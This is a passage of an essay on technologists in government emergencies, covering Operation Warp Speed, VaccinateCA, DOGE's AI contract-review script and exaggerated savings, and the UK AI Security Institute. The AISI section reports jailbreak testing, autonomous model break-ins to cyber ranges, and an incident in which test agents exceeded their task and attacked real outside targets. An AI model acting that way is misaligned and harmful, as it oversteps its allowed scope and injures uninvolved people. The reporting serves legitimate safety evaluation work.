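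The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not Slaoui or Perna, decided whether a vaccine was safe, and it could authorise a product for emergency use before full approval. GAO's *COVID-19* (2020) called for more openness about these authorisations. The arrangement still separated the people under pressure to deliver a vaccine from those who judged it.

The military side dealt with factories and shipping. Vaccine plants were short of materials and trained staff, and one told the auditors that it waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that had usually shipped within a week. Officials drew up a list of supplies that all six vaccines needed and helped speed equipment through customs. They also asked for 16 military personnel to fill quality-control jobs at two plants until the manufacturers could hire their own staff. The scarce skill was running a vaccine production line, which takes training that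 neither military officers nor software companies can provide at short notice.

The FDA authorised two vaccines in December 2020, each about 95% effective in trials. By August 2021 it had authorised three of the six, according to GAO's online tracker, so backing several proved sensible. Production was slower than planned. By the end of January 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March.

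Perna made his worst public mistake in the part of the work he knew least about. In mid-December 2020, several states found that their next deliveries would be much smaller than forecast. Perna apologised and explained that he had counted doses the companies had made, some of which had not yet cleared the quality checks required before release. Anyone who had worked in vaccine manufacturing would have known about this delay. State officials noticed the mistake first because they were planning clinics around the forecast doses.

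The partnership stopped using the name Operation Warp Speed when the administration changed in January 2021, and the health department later took over its work with some issues still unresolved, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2022).

### Finding a dose

Operation Warp Speed delivered vaccine to states and pharmacy chains. States passed doses to counties, and counties passed them to clinics and community groups, using computer systems that often could not exchange data. *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022), from the economics blog Marginal Revolution, explained that nobody in the chain could see the whole supply.

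In mid-January 2021, California reported that it had used 27% of the doses it had received, which put it 49th among the states. McKenzie, in *The Story of VaccinateCA*, took this to mean that the other 73% were still in freezers. Some of the gap may have been late reporting, but Californians were struggling to find doses. Tim Schwartz asked his local pharmacist, who had heard from head office only that the shop might get some in future. The state's health website had no links to appointments and no help desk (McClurg, 2021).

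McKenzie, an American software specialist living in Japan, suggested on Twitter on 14 January that somebody build a directory. The volunteers who responded became VaccinateCA. They called pharmacies and hospitals, asked whether they had vaccine and who could get it, and published the answers on a website.

Willison, one of the project's engineers, deliberately chose well-established tools for the software because they were "boring technology", and planned to ask the volunteers who used the existing database most what worked and what did not (*Getting started*). The hard part was telephoning pharmacists, who might know that doses had arrived that morning before any website showed it, or might know only what head office had said. Eligibility rules also differed between counties, so a list of addresses was of little use without each site's own rules. When the team later extended the project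 to the whole country as Vaccinate The States, it had to match entries for the same pharmacy across different lists and add missing counties to about 1,200 locations (Willison).

McKenzie believes the project probably saved a few thousand lives, according to Complex Systems' *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*. This is a founder's estimate and is hard to check. Someone who found a dose through the site may have taken one that would otherwise have gone to another person the same week, so the project saved lives only to the extent that it got doses used sooner or directed them to people at greater risk. Both are plausible, since so many doses were apparently unused in January.

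The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had already paid the consultancy Deloitte about $44 million for a booking system, the Vaccine Administration Management System, which it offered to states free of charge. MIT Technology Review reported in January 2021 that appointments disappeared at random, people had trouble registering, and the software locked clinic staff out of their records. The CDC attributed some of the trouble to user error. Many states chose other products. Clinic staff knew which faults mattered because they had patients waiting, and a trial in a few busy clinics would probably have exposed most of these faults before the launch.

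The national vaccine finder worked much better. It built on VaccineFinder, a directory that Boston Children's Hospital ran with the CDC, and the US Digital Service helped turn it into Vaccines.gov in the spring of 2021. The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee credits the Digital Service with the system and says that more than 100 million people used it. His account omits the hospital, the CDC and the thousands of pharmacies and clinics that had to report their stock every day. The team also had to allow for the fact that doses in stock might already be reserved for people with appointments. The technologists' main contribution was to put the information from pharmacy chains and health departments into one form that the public could search.

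By the time Vaccines.gov launched, doses were becoming easier to find almost everywhere, so its popularity is weak evidence of how much it sped up vaccination. VaccinateCA had fewer users but launched during the worst weeks of the shortage.

### What writers on AI policy have drawn from it

In early 2025, Lee cited the vaccine finder when he warned that losing government technologists would leave the United States unprepared for a crisis, particularly one caused by AI. The example gives his warning some support, because the government already employed people who could improve a public website in weeks and would have had trouble hiring them during the emergency. But across the three efforts, software skill was seldom the main shortage.

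Wasil drew the lesson that governments should detect AI emergencies early, write a playbook of options in advance, respond quickly and have a clear chain of command. His model was the White House pandemic office that Congress created after Covid-19, which coordinates agencies, runs drills and advises the president. He worried that the Biden administration's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, concentrated on testing models and did not settle what the government should do if a test gave an alarming result.

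The need for a playbook is the easiest of these lessons to accept, but also the easiest to apply badly. Britain's pandemic plan was mainly for influenza, and the Covid-19 inquiry concluded in its first report, in 2024, that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. AI emergencies vary more than epidemics do, so a plan for one kind of accident could be even less useful.

Warp Speed had a clear chain of command, which let officials place contracts, move equipment and lend staff across two departments. Federal command effectively ended once the states had the doses, which is when the confusion over appointments began. A clear chain that reached the pharmacies would have helped, but the federal government had no simple way to create one because the states run most public health services. An AI emergency could present the same difficulty, because companies, states and utilities would own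 most of the systems involved.

The contact-tracing app had a clear chain of command from the beginning. Gould had executive responsibility, and Hancock, the health secretary, made the important decisions. NHSX still persisted with a design that foreign experience had already called into question. The chain of command did help once the bad test results arrived, since Hancock ordered the switch three days later.

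NHSX could switch because it had spent six weeks building a rival version and had tested the two against each other. Warp Speed likewise had six vaccines under way. In both cases officials had paid for an alternative before they knew they would need it, and the spending would have looked like waste if the first choice had worked. Wasil's playbook of options is similar, but an option on paper is much weaker than one that already runs. In LawAI's scenario, grid operators had to decide whether to abandon a suspect AI monitor. They could go back to their older separate systems only if somebody had kept those systems working and staff still knew how to use them.

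## The Department of Government Efficiency, 2025 to 2026

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was President Trump's campaign to cut federal spending and staff. It put small teams, usually including an engineer, inside agencies and gave some of them access to agency data. The teams were there mainly to find things to cancel, whereas the US Digital Service had lent engineers to agencies that had a service to repair.

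### Legal form, people and access

Despite its name, DOGE was not a department, because only Congress can create one. An executive order in January 2025 turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service and set up a temporary organisation inside it, due to close on 4 July 2026. The order also told every agency head to create a DOGE team. According to GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026), a team generally had a lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. A second order, on 26 February, told agency heads, in consultation with their teams, to review contracts and grants and end or change them where appropriate. Formally, the teams only gave advice, and agency heads kept the legal power to cancel a contract or dismiss an employee.

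Elon Musk was the effort's de facto head until the end of May 2025. He was a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep outside work. Defense One (2026) noted that his companies received billions of dollars in federal contracts while he served.

GAO later identified 206 DOGE personnel in the White House and its offices, at least 128 of whom had left those posts by the end of January 2026. Defense One reported that 127 of the 206 had titles such as digital services expert or consultant, so more than half were technologists, at least by title. GAO could not determine the appointment type of more than 150 of the 206 because many agencies did not provide the information.

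Some recruits had little experience of the work they were sent to examine. NPR (2025) reported that a 23-year-old former SpaceX intern and a Miami venture capitalist had accounts on classified networks that hold details of American nuclear weapons. Neither appeared to have worked with nuclear weapons or classified information before. The Energy Department denied that the two had access.

The best-documented case of access concerns the Treasury's payment systems. In April 2026, GAO reported that the department had given a DOGE associate access without fully following its own security controls, according to Government Executive's *Treasury missed security controls in giving DOGE system access, GAO finds* (2026). The associate sent payment information to another agency's DOGE team without encrypting it or getting approval. GAO said this happened partly because the Treasury bureau that runs the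 systems had not put all the necessary controls in place. *Letter to Treasury re GAO DOGE Access Report* (2026) adds that the information concerned foreign aid and may have exposed the personal details of more than 350 people.

A second DOGE employee had no account but could ask bureau staff to bring up any payment data. The bureau could not later list what that person had seen. A team responding to an AI emergency might need access just as quickly, so a system for recording what outsiders look at would have to exist before they arrived.

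On 4 July 2026, DOGE announced on its official social media account that its formal mission had ended. The temporary organisation closed that day, though the executive order set no end date for the US DOGE Service. Some DOGE staff kept senior government posts. FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money* reported in September that the Treasury's chief information officer had entered government through DOGE and that his counterpart at the Department of Homeland Security also had a DOGE background.

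### The case for DOGE

DOGE's supporters could argue that it was free of some constraints that had held back earlier reformers. The Digital Service could not order an agency to change anything, and 18F got into trouble for starting work before its clients had signed. DOGE had the backing of a presidential order and a team in each agency, and in some places it could see directly what the government was paying and to whom. It did not have to wait for an invitation or rely on an agency's own account of its work. On this view, the procedures that slowed earlier teams also protected spending that nobody had questioned for years.

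Supporters made the argument for speed in similar terms. A White House spokeswoman told NPR that the president had "a clear mandate to reduce waste, fraud, and abuse". The press secretary at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that, as far as the department knew, nobody had ever reviewed its contracts in this way before, and called the review a "commonsense precedent". The second executive order allowed agencies 30 days for these reviews. Sahil Lavingia, a DOGE engineer at the department, told ProPublica that nobody could check 90,000 contracts by hand in that time. (The department put the number at 76,000.)

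DOGE's speed produced some results. The February order also told agencies to build software requiring a written justification for each payment. Homeland Security briefly paused payments on many of its contracts and grants, and built such a tool in the spring of 2025, a pace few federal software projects match. The gain was modest, since the department dropped the tool in May 2026 after concluding that its existing controls were enough.

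DOGE can also fairly claim some real savings. GAO examined 21 contracts and found that agencies had released $77.8 million set aside for them. Ending office leases saved another $31.8 million, before moving costs. After Trump and Musk drew attention to very old people in Social Security records, the agency began to correct a fault that its inspector general had been reporting since 2015.

### The claimed savings

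DOGE published its savings on a web page called the Wall of Receipts. By 7 July 2026 the page listed $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases, and DOGE claimed $215 billion including other categories. GAO reviewed the $110 billion and published its findings on 6 August 2026.

GAO's auditors matched as many entries as they could with federal spending databases, then looked more closely at 31 contracts, 12 grants and all 264 leases. The contracts came from the Defense Department, the health department and USAID, the three agencies with the largest claimed savings. USAID did not respond, which left 21 contracts. The contract sample is not representative of the whole list, because 25 of the original 31 were among their agency's largest claims, but it covers entries that mattered most to the total. GAO received the health department's grant files too late to use them fully. DOGE did not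 respond to any of GAO's requests.

Grants made up $49 billion of the claimed savings, and GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96% of that amount. DOGE said it subtracted the money already committed to an award from the award's total value. But the official public database does not record a total value for grants, so nobody outside DOGE could repeat the calculation. GAO tried three other formulas, which reproduced DOGE's figures for only about 4% of the grant savings. This does not show that the other 96% was false.

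The contract figures were easier to test. DOGE marked every contract on its list as terminated, but GAO found no termination for 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings. GAO's overview gives the number as "almost 2,000". The true number may be slightly lower than 2,503 because officials never updated the records of several thousand USAID contracts. Agencies may also have reduced some of the 2,503 contracts without ending them.

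The formula was also a poor measure of savings. A contract's total value is the most the government could spend under it, including optional extra years. Cancelling the contract saves that amount only if the government would have spent all of it and does not spend the money on another contract instead. DOGE did not apply the formula consistently, and GAO could match it to only 27.5% of the claimed contract savings.

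One Air Force contract shows how little a cancellation could save. The Air Force was buying a modernised financial management system for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, and DOGE reported more than $28 million in savings after officials cut optional work and extra years from the contract. Officials then extended the contract by six months and gave the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to complete the same work. Even without the cost of the extension, the new contract was worth nearly as much as the claimed saving. A senior Air Force contracting official told GAO that buying this way can raise costs, partly because labour rates go up and the government loses the lower prices that competition might bring.

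| What DOGE listed | Saving it reported | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| IT support for more than 700 military medical facilities | Over $1.7 billion | Officials left the contract unchanged, so it saved nothing |
| IT modernisation at more than 187 Air Force sites | $4 billion | The Air Force lowered the contract's ceiling by $3.75 billion but could raise it again |
| Updating other Air Force IT systems | $62.7 million | The Air Force released $21.6 million, then added $7.3 million for an extension and moved to a new contract |
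| A public health reporting registry | $14.7 million | The contract ended on schedule with $141,489 left over |
| 264 office leases | $113 million | $31.8 million, not counting moving costs or termination fees |
| Medical support for Covid-19 testing | Nothing | The health department released about $50 million before the contract expired |

The lease total was wrong partly because the individual entries added up to only $53.5 million. GSA was also already ending 108 of the 264 leases before DOGE existed. DOGE had originally listed 679 leases but removed 415 once the government no longer planned to end them. In one such case, the building's owner refused to withdraw the termination, and GSA had to sign a new lease costing over $1.5 million more a year.

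In September, GAO reached a similar conclusion about Homeland Security, which had estimated that its terminations could avoid $10.5 billion in costs. GAO's *DHS 2025 Contract Terminations* traced about 95% of that sum to 30 technology contracts that would have run until 2034. The department still needed the equipment and services, and in 2025 it committed more than $1.7 billion to them through government-wide contracts. These contracts may prove cheaper in the long run, but nobody knows yet. By the end of March 2026, the department had released a net $92 million from the 438 contracts it ended or cut. A spokesperson defended the department's wider cost-cutting, according to Columbia Gorge News.

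*Federal agencies are rehiring workers and spending more* (Fowler, Bond and McLaughlin, 2025) reported that the federal government spent $6.66 trillion between October 2024 and August 2025, $376 billion (about 6%) more than in the same months a year earlier. This is weak evidence against DOGE, because the period includes more than three months of the Biden administration. In addition, about 64% of spending went to Social Security, health programmes, other benefits and veterans' services, and changing these substantially would take an act of Congress.

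Contracts, grants and leases are a closer test because DOGE set out to cut them. According to GAO, the government committed $2.04 trillion to them in fiscal 2025, up from $1.97 trillion. Spending commitments might have risen faster without DOGE, but Musk's eventual target was $1 trillion in cuts by the end of September 2025.

### An AI script for veterans' contracts

Lavingia joined the Department of Veterans Affairs on 17 March 2025. He had nearly 15 years' experience as a software engineer and had founded Gumroad, a small e-commerce company, but had no background in health care or government. By his second day he had written a script, with AI's help, to find contracts the department could do without. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of contracts the script had flagged, and in June 2025 reported what half a dozen experts in AI and procurement thought of them.

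The script gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, roughly 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract's number and total value. In a second pass over the same text, it assessed whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for a contract the department could cancel. The two most influential tests were whether the work directly supported patient care and whether the department's own staff could do it. The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

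The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also flagged internet service for the department's offices, because an internet connection is several steps removed from treating a patient. The clearest error in ProPublica's examination of the instructions involved a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which hospital staff use to move patients safely. The model failed to extract any details from that contract but flagged it anyway.

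A contracting officer would have known that public databases already held accurate values, and that the opening pages of a federal contract contain only summary information. A hospital manager would have known that doctors and nurses need lifts, an internet connection and the audits that keep medical records and bills accurate. More than 500 contracts were on the list on the grounds that staff could take over the work. Anyone in the personnel office could have pointed out that the department was under a hiring freeze, and Lavingia conceded that it could not hire people to do the work.

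Some of the faults were ordinary engineering mistakes. A careful engineer would have checked the model's figures against the public database and noticed that the model had given more than a thousand contracts the same price. Lavingia blamed a lack of time and said he had to use the model the department already had. A newer model could have read each contract in full, but somebody would still have had to explain what a hospital cannot do without. The original instructions told the model not to flag direct patient care, but ProPublica found that the only instructions added in response to earlier errors told it to flag more contracts.

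The department said that people made the final decisions. Its press secretary said that contracting experts and senior staff reviewed every contract several times, and Lavingia said nobody ended one without human review. "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says," he told ProPublica. The department had ended nearly 600 contracts, at least two dozen of which were on the script's list. One of these was to maintain a gene sequencer used to develop better cancer treatments. The overlap does not prove that the script caused the cancellations. But human review was a weaker check than these statements suggest if reviewers worked as they had before Lavingia arrived, when some had a few hours to defend a contract in no more than 255 characters.

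In the same month, a senior official at the department emailed DOGE about a more promising use of AI. Veterans waited an average of 130 days for a decision on a disability claim, and a small pilot had processed 3% of recent claims in under 30 days. The official wanted to raise that share to 30% and then higher. That project would have been much closer to the Digital Service's work on Medicaid renewals, with a clear goal and a result the team could measure.

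### Very old people in Social Security records

In February 2025, Trump and Musk claimed that tens of millions of dead people over the age of 100 were receiving Social Security payments, according to CBS News' *New Social Security chief refutes claims of deceased people*. Scripps News quoted Musk as saying, "We got people in there who are 150 years old."

Reading an audit that was already public would have corrected the mistake. The Social Security Administration (SSA) keeps one file on everyone who has ever received a Social Security number and separate records of whom it pays. The SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Numberholders Age 100 or Older Who Did Not Have Death Information* (2023) found 18.9 million people in the first file who were born in 1920 or earlier and had no recorded date of death. The agency was paying about 44,000 of them. The Census Bureau estimated that about 86,000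 people aged 100 or over lived in the United States, so it is plausible that those 44,000 recipients were alive.

The auditors thought that most of the 18.9 million had died decades ago, before deaths were reported electronically. About 98% were receiving no payments and had no reported earnings in the past 50 years. The agency also stops payments automatically when a person passes 115 (Fortune, 2025). A specialist, or a good engineer who had asked what the file was for, would have compared the list with the payment records before drawing any conclusion.

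The correction came from Lee Dudek, the acting commissioner, whom Trump had chosen. In the Social Security Administration's *Statement from Lee Dudek, Acting Commissioner, about Commitment to Agency Transparency* (2025), he explained that the people on the list had no date of death in the agency's records and were "not necessarily receiving benefits". It was hard to dismiss him as a hostile bureaucrat, because he also praised DOGE and said its staff could read the agency's data but not change it.

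Musk was wrong about the payments, but the missing death dates were a real problem. Other agencies use Social Security's death records to avoid paying dead people. Between 2016 and 2020, employers and individuals reported about $8.5 billion of earnings under 139,211 Social Security numbers belonging to people aged 100 or over, which raised concerns about misuse. The inspector general had asked the agency to fix the records in 2015 and again in 2023.

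The agency had refused to correct the records, estimating that this would cost between $5.5 million and $9.7 million and bring it little benefit. It also feared that marking people as presumed dead could release the personal details of some who were still alive. This concern was reasonable, although 2.5 million of the people had a date of death elsewhere in the agency's records. On 5 March 2025, the Social Security Administration's *Social Security Addressing Aged Records* (2025) announced significant progress in identifying and correcting the records. Dudek thanked the president for highlighting the problem. Political pressure seems to have led the agency to act after two audits had failed to, even though the claim behind that pressure was false.

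### The nuclear weapons staff

On 13 February 2025, the Energy Department sent dismissal notices to staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American nuclear weapons. CNN (2025) put the number at more than 300, while the Energy Department put it at fewer than 50, mostly in administrative and clerical roles. A week later, the NNSA (2025) told Senator Edward Markey that it had issued 177 notices and withdrawn 150, leaving 27 dismissals in place.

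The agency had received a list of about 300 probationary employees in late January. Managers had 200 characters to explain why each job mattered, and the administration refused most of the exemptions they requested, according to NPR's *Trump firings cause chaos at agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons* (2025). CNN reported that the people dismissed included staff who inspect weapons at the factories and staff who write the requirements contractors must follow. About 30% of the cuts were at the Pantex plant in Texas, where workers reassemble warheads, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration tries to bring back fired nuclear weapons workers* (2025).

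A federal personnel specialist would have known that "probationary" employees are not all new. The list included long-serving employees who were on probation only because they had recently become supervisors or senior executives. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, told a Senate hearing that he had taken the term, which he remembered as "provisional employees", to mean recent recruits still in training. "That was a screw up. That was on me," he said, according to a transcript published by Senator Mark Kelly's office.

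A nuclear specialist would have known that contractors build the weapons while federal staff supervise and inspect their work, so losing even a few inspectors leaves a gap in oversight. Replacing them is also slow, because security clearance and training can take 18 months or more, according to a former head of the agency (Natter, 2025, *Dismissed nuclear bomb specialists recalled by Energy Department*).

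Wright said he realised his mistake within 24 hours and called the critical staff back, and that all but two returned. The lasting harm is hard to judge. One employee asked NPR why anybody would want such a job after this, but that early reaction isn't evidence that people later resigned.

It is not clear that DOGE chose whom to dismiss, and nobody has shown that one of its engineers picked the names. NPR blamed the firings on DOGE's drive to shrink the workforce, while the letters cited instructions from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency. Wright testified that nobody had told him whom to cut or how many. His account takes the blame off the White House, but it also reflects badly on him, and he gave it under questioning.

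### Is DOGE a fair test of technologists?

The main objection to using DOGE as evidence is that it was a political project to cut spending, so we can learn little from its failures about what technologists do in government. There is a lot of truth in this. The nuclear agency told Markey that the cuts supported the president's commitment to a smaller government. Homeland Security's own units screened the lists that DOGE and GSA sent, and only about 15 of the listed contracts ended as a result. The president's order, not an engineer, set the 30-day deadline that Lavingia called impossible. Many of the Digital Service's technologists wanted no part in what replaced it and resigned.

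A well-informed official who wanted the same cuts might still have ended diversity programmes, cancelled foreign aid and decided that maintaining a gene sequencer was not essential. The harm from those choices is due to DOGE's aims, so more expertise would not have prevented it and might have made the cuts more thorough. People who share those aims will not regard all of it as harm.

The same official would not have cut work from a contract and then paid the same company almost as much to complete it, or dismissed nuclear staff and recalled them a day later. DOGE's methods, or the haste it encouraged, caused that harm, which defeated the administration's own purposes. Fowler and colleagues also found that GSA offered jobs back to about 285 of the 600 to 700 people it had cut from the division that manages federal buildings. Its remaining staff were rushing to find offices for immigration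 agents after DOGE had pushed to end many federal leases. An experienced property manager who supported all the president's goals would have objected to these decisions.

The exaggerated savings are harder to classify. Confusing a contract's ceiling with its cost could have been an honest mistake in February 2025. But the page still listed $1.7 billion in savings from a military health IT contract in July 2026, long after DOGE had agreed to leave the contract alone, so ignorance cannot explain the error. Either nobody was maintaining the page or somebody preferred the larger total.

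DOGE is therefore poor evidence about whether engineers are useful to government. It is better evidence about what happens when people with speed and access do not have to listen to those who know the work. The teams that repaired Medicaid renewals also had engineers and little time, but state officials made the final decisions and caseworkers were in the room. Under DOGE, Veterans' department staff had 255 characters to justify a contract, and nuclear managers had 200 to explain why a job mattered.

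The military health contract offers the closest comparison within DOGE. DOGE had marked it for termination, as it had many others, but this time Defense Department managers and contracting officials met with DOGE and explained what the work involved. DOGE then agreed to take no action. Its aims were the same as in the other cases, and a conversation was enough to change its decision. This is only one case, though, and defence officials may have had more influence than their counterparts elsewhere.

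## The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its staff advise officials, research ways to make frontier models safer, and test those models, often before companies release them. The government set it up specifically for AI preparedness, which makes it the nearest existing test of what technologists can contribute to that work. It covers only part of the work, because other bodies enforce rules, plan for emergencies and keep services running.

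### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 the government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, and in June it appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as chair. The group had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce by the time of its first progress report, in which Hogarth wrote that the department had employed only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. In November 2023, during an international summit at Bletchley Park, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

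In DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers gave the new body three jobs: testing advanced AI systems, researching AI safety and sharing information. The institute would not act as a regulator, and it would not declare any model safe, because no set of tests could cover everything a model might do.

Since then the institute has grown from dozens of staff to hundreds, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. It has survived a change of governing party and two changes of prime minister, although it has no statute of its own, like the US Digital Service.

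The table shows the AI Security Institute's leaders in 2026. It combines the institute's own list with later appointments from government announcements and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

| Post | Holder | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Ian Hogarth | Technology investor and entrepreneur |
| Vice-chair, from September | Jade Leung | Led the governance team at OpenAI, then became the institute's chief technology officer |
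| Director, from August | Henry de Zoete | Government adviser and start-up founder |
| Chief strategy officer, from August | Nate Burnikell | Civil servant who had led the institute's research and evaluation teams |
| Chief scientist | Geoffrey Irving | Led research teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Research director | Christopher Summerfield | Oxford neuroscientist who also worked at Google DeepMind |

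Researchers run the science, but none of the institute's three directors came from an AI company. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was a civil servant. His successor, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency (Transformer, *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, 2025). The third, Henry de Zoete, had advised the prime minister on AI in 2023 and 2024 and led the work to set up the institute, according to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He also spent three years on the advisory board of the Government Digital Service (Oxford Martin School, *Henry de Zoete*).

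Burnikell's career is perhaps the most instructive, because he is the kind of established official LawAI had in mind, one who learned enough about AI to manage the experts. The official biography *Nate Burnikell* lists work on Covid-19, supply chains and housing for Ukrainian refugees before he joined the 2023 taskforce. He later set research strategy and led technical teams.

### Money, pay and recruitment

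The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. Its funding is several times what the US Digital Service received in 2016, probably in part because long tests of frontier models are expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) reported that rapidly rising computing costs were putting financial pressure on evaluators across the field.

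The institute has advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, made up of a basic salary and a technical allowance. The allowance eases the kind of pay limit that held back the farm payments programme, but the institute still pays less than private employers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, nonetheless credit it with bringing top technical people into government. The work must be part of the attraction, because very few employers let researchers examine unreleased models from competing companies.

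The AI Security Institute has also loosened the usual hiring rules. It can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but applicants for other jobs must meet the civil service's nationality rules. Its interviewers do not insist on the rigid answer formats common elsewhere in the civil service. Technical candidates typically take proficiency tests and talk to non-technical staff, according to the institute's *Sub Team Lead* advert.

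### How the teams mix skills

The institute's public description does not break down its technical staff by discipline, so the share who are machine learning researchers is unclear. Its research areas give a better idea of the mix of disciplines. The questions in the table below paraphrase the institute's own, except in the chemistry and biology row. The last column is an estimate of what answering each question requires beyond knowledge of AI.

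| Area | Question | Other knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | How much can AI help with cyberattacks? | Network security and how real attackers work |
| Chemistry and biology | Can AI help a novice do dangerous laboratory work? | Laboratory experience |
| Safeguards | How well do a model's protections prevent misuse? | Practice at breaking protections |
| Alignment and control | Do models behave as intended, and can people control them if not? | Security engineering |
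| Human influence | Can AI change people's views or reduce their autonomy? | Psychology and survey methods |
| Societal resilience | How can society adapt as critical sectors adopt AI? | Knowledge of each sector |

The AI Security Institute seems to place engineers inside its subject teams. The eight openings it listed in October 2026 included a senior software engineer for the chemistry and biology team and an engineering lead for the human influence team. Eight adverts are thin evidence, but they suggest that a biologist there can work closely with an engineer without having to request one from a central pool.

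The institute's human influence work needs social scientists. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them from the institute, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss politics with chatbots and measured how much their opinions changed. The methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Engineers could have built the chatbots, but measuring a change of opinion properly requires a control group, a well-worded survey and a large sample.

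The institute turns to other parts of government for secret or specialised knowledge. Its main partner on hacking is the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises the country on cyber defence. Government defence scientists also work closely with the institute, according to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*.

AI companies give the institute early access to their models, and it tells them about the weaknesses it finds so that they can fix them. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on tests of more than 30 models, describes how staff searched for a "universal jailbreak", a single trick that works on many requests. Finding one took them about 10 minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. They still found a way past the protections of every system they tested.

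### Testing what models can break into

The institute has made its cyber tests much harder over three years, and models have kept catching up. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level hacking tasks. By late 2025, they completed about half, and one model had finished a task that normally requires a person with over ten years' experience.

Performance on single tasks is weak evidence of whether a model could carry out a whole attack, so the institute also builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range modelled on a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on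 1 December. The costs and times below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models had no human help, and they built or repaired some of their own tools, something the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before.

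These results need several qualifications. OpenAI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test, so the public version should be harder to misuse. No defenders were watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. Even so, the result surprised the range's builders. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," de Zoete wrote.

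Several kinds of expertise went into the result. The institute's engineers ran the models and recorded what they did. SpecterOps, a security company, helped build the network, and the NCSC reviewed its design. Without SpecterOps and the NCSC, the institute could have shown that a model had passed a test AI researchers had invented, but would have had trouble arguing that the test resembled a well-run company's network. The NCSC also used the finding to advise organisations to reassess their resilience now.

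Zero Energy took five months to design and build, and the models beat it the first time the institute used it. If models keep beating new tests this quickly, good tests will be scarcer than people who can run them, and making good tests depends heavily on security specialists.

### An accident during testing

The institute also learned in 2026 that testing dangerous abilities is risky. In August it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone well beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people. The testers had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used it against targets outside the test.

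The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, published on 1 October 2026, describes three changes: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests, and a review of how the institute designs them. The National Cyber Security Centre supported the work, and the institute then resumed most of its testing.

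The institute was not alone, since OpenAI's models had breached the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing in July. But the accident shows that a body full of AI experts will not necessarily handle AI safely. The testers thought carefully about making the test realistic but not carefully enough about containing it. Containment is ordinary security work, and an agency that runs sensitive networks every day has far more practice at it than a research team.

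The institute publicly disclosed its mistake, explained the cause and stopped the tests until it had made changes. In the same situation, 18F left an inaccurate blog post uncorrected.

### A biology test with people in it

A quiz can show what a model knows about viruses, but not whether an untrained person could use that knowledge. For the trends report, the institute therefore compared two similar groups of people with no specialist background, one that could use an AI model and one that had only the internet. Both groups had to write a plan for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic sequence alone. The people with AI were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible plan.

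AI researchers know which models to include and how to get the best performance from them, and social scientists know how to set up a fair comparison between two groups. But only someone who has done this kind of laboratory work can choose a task that matters and recognise a plan that would fail.

Laboratory experience also matters when officials interpret the number. Writing a feasible plan is much easier than carrying it out, because laboratory work depends on skills that people usually learn by practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a laboratory. Only 5.2% of those with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual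 tasks.

The two results are compatible, since AI may have made lab work much easier to plan but not much easier to carry out. So few people finished in either group of the trial that it could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. A minister who saw only the first study would probably overestimate the risk from mid-2025 models, and one who saw only the second might underestimate the risk from current ones. The trends report also found that the best models were up to 90% better than human experts at advising on experiments that had gone wrong, which is the kind of help a novice in a lab would want.

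### Models that are harder to watch

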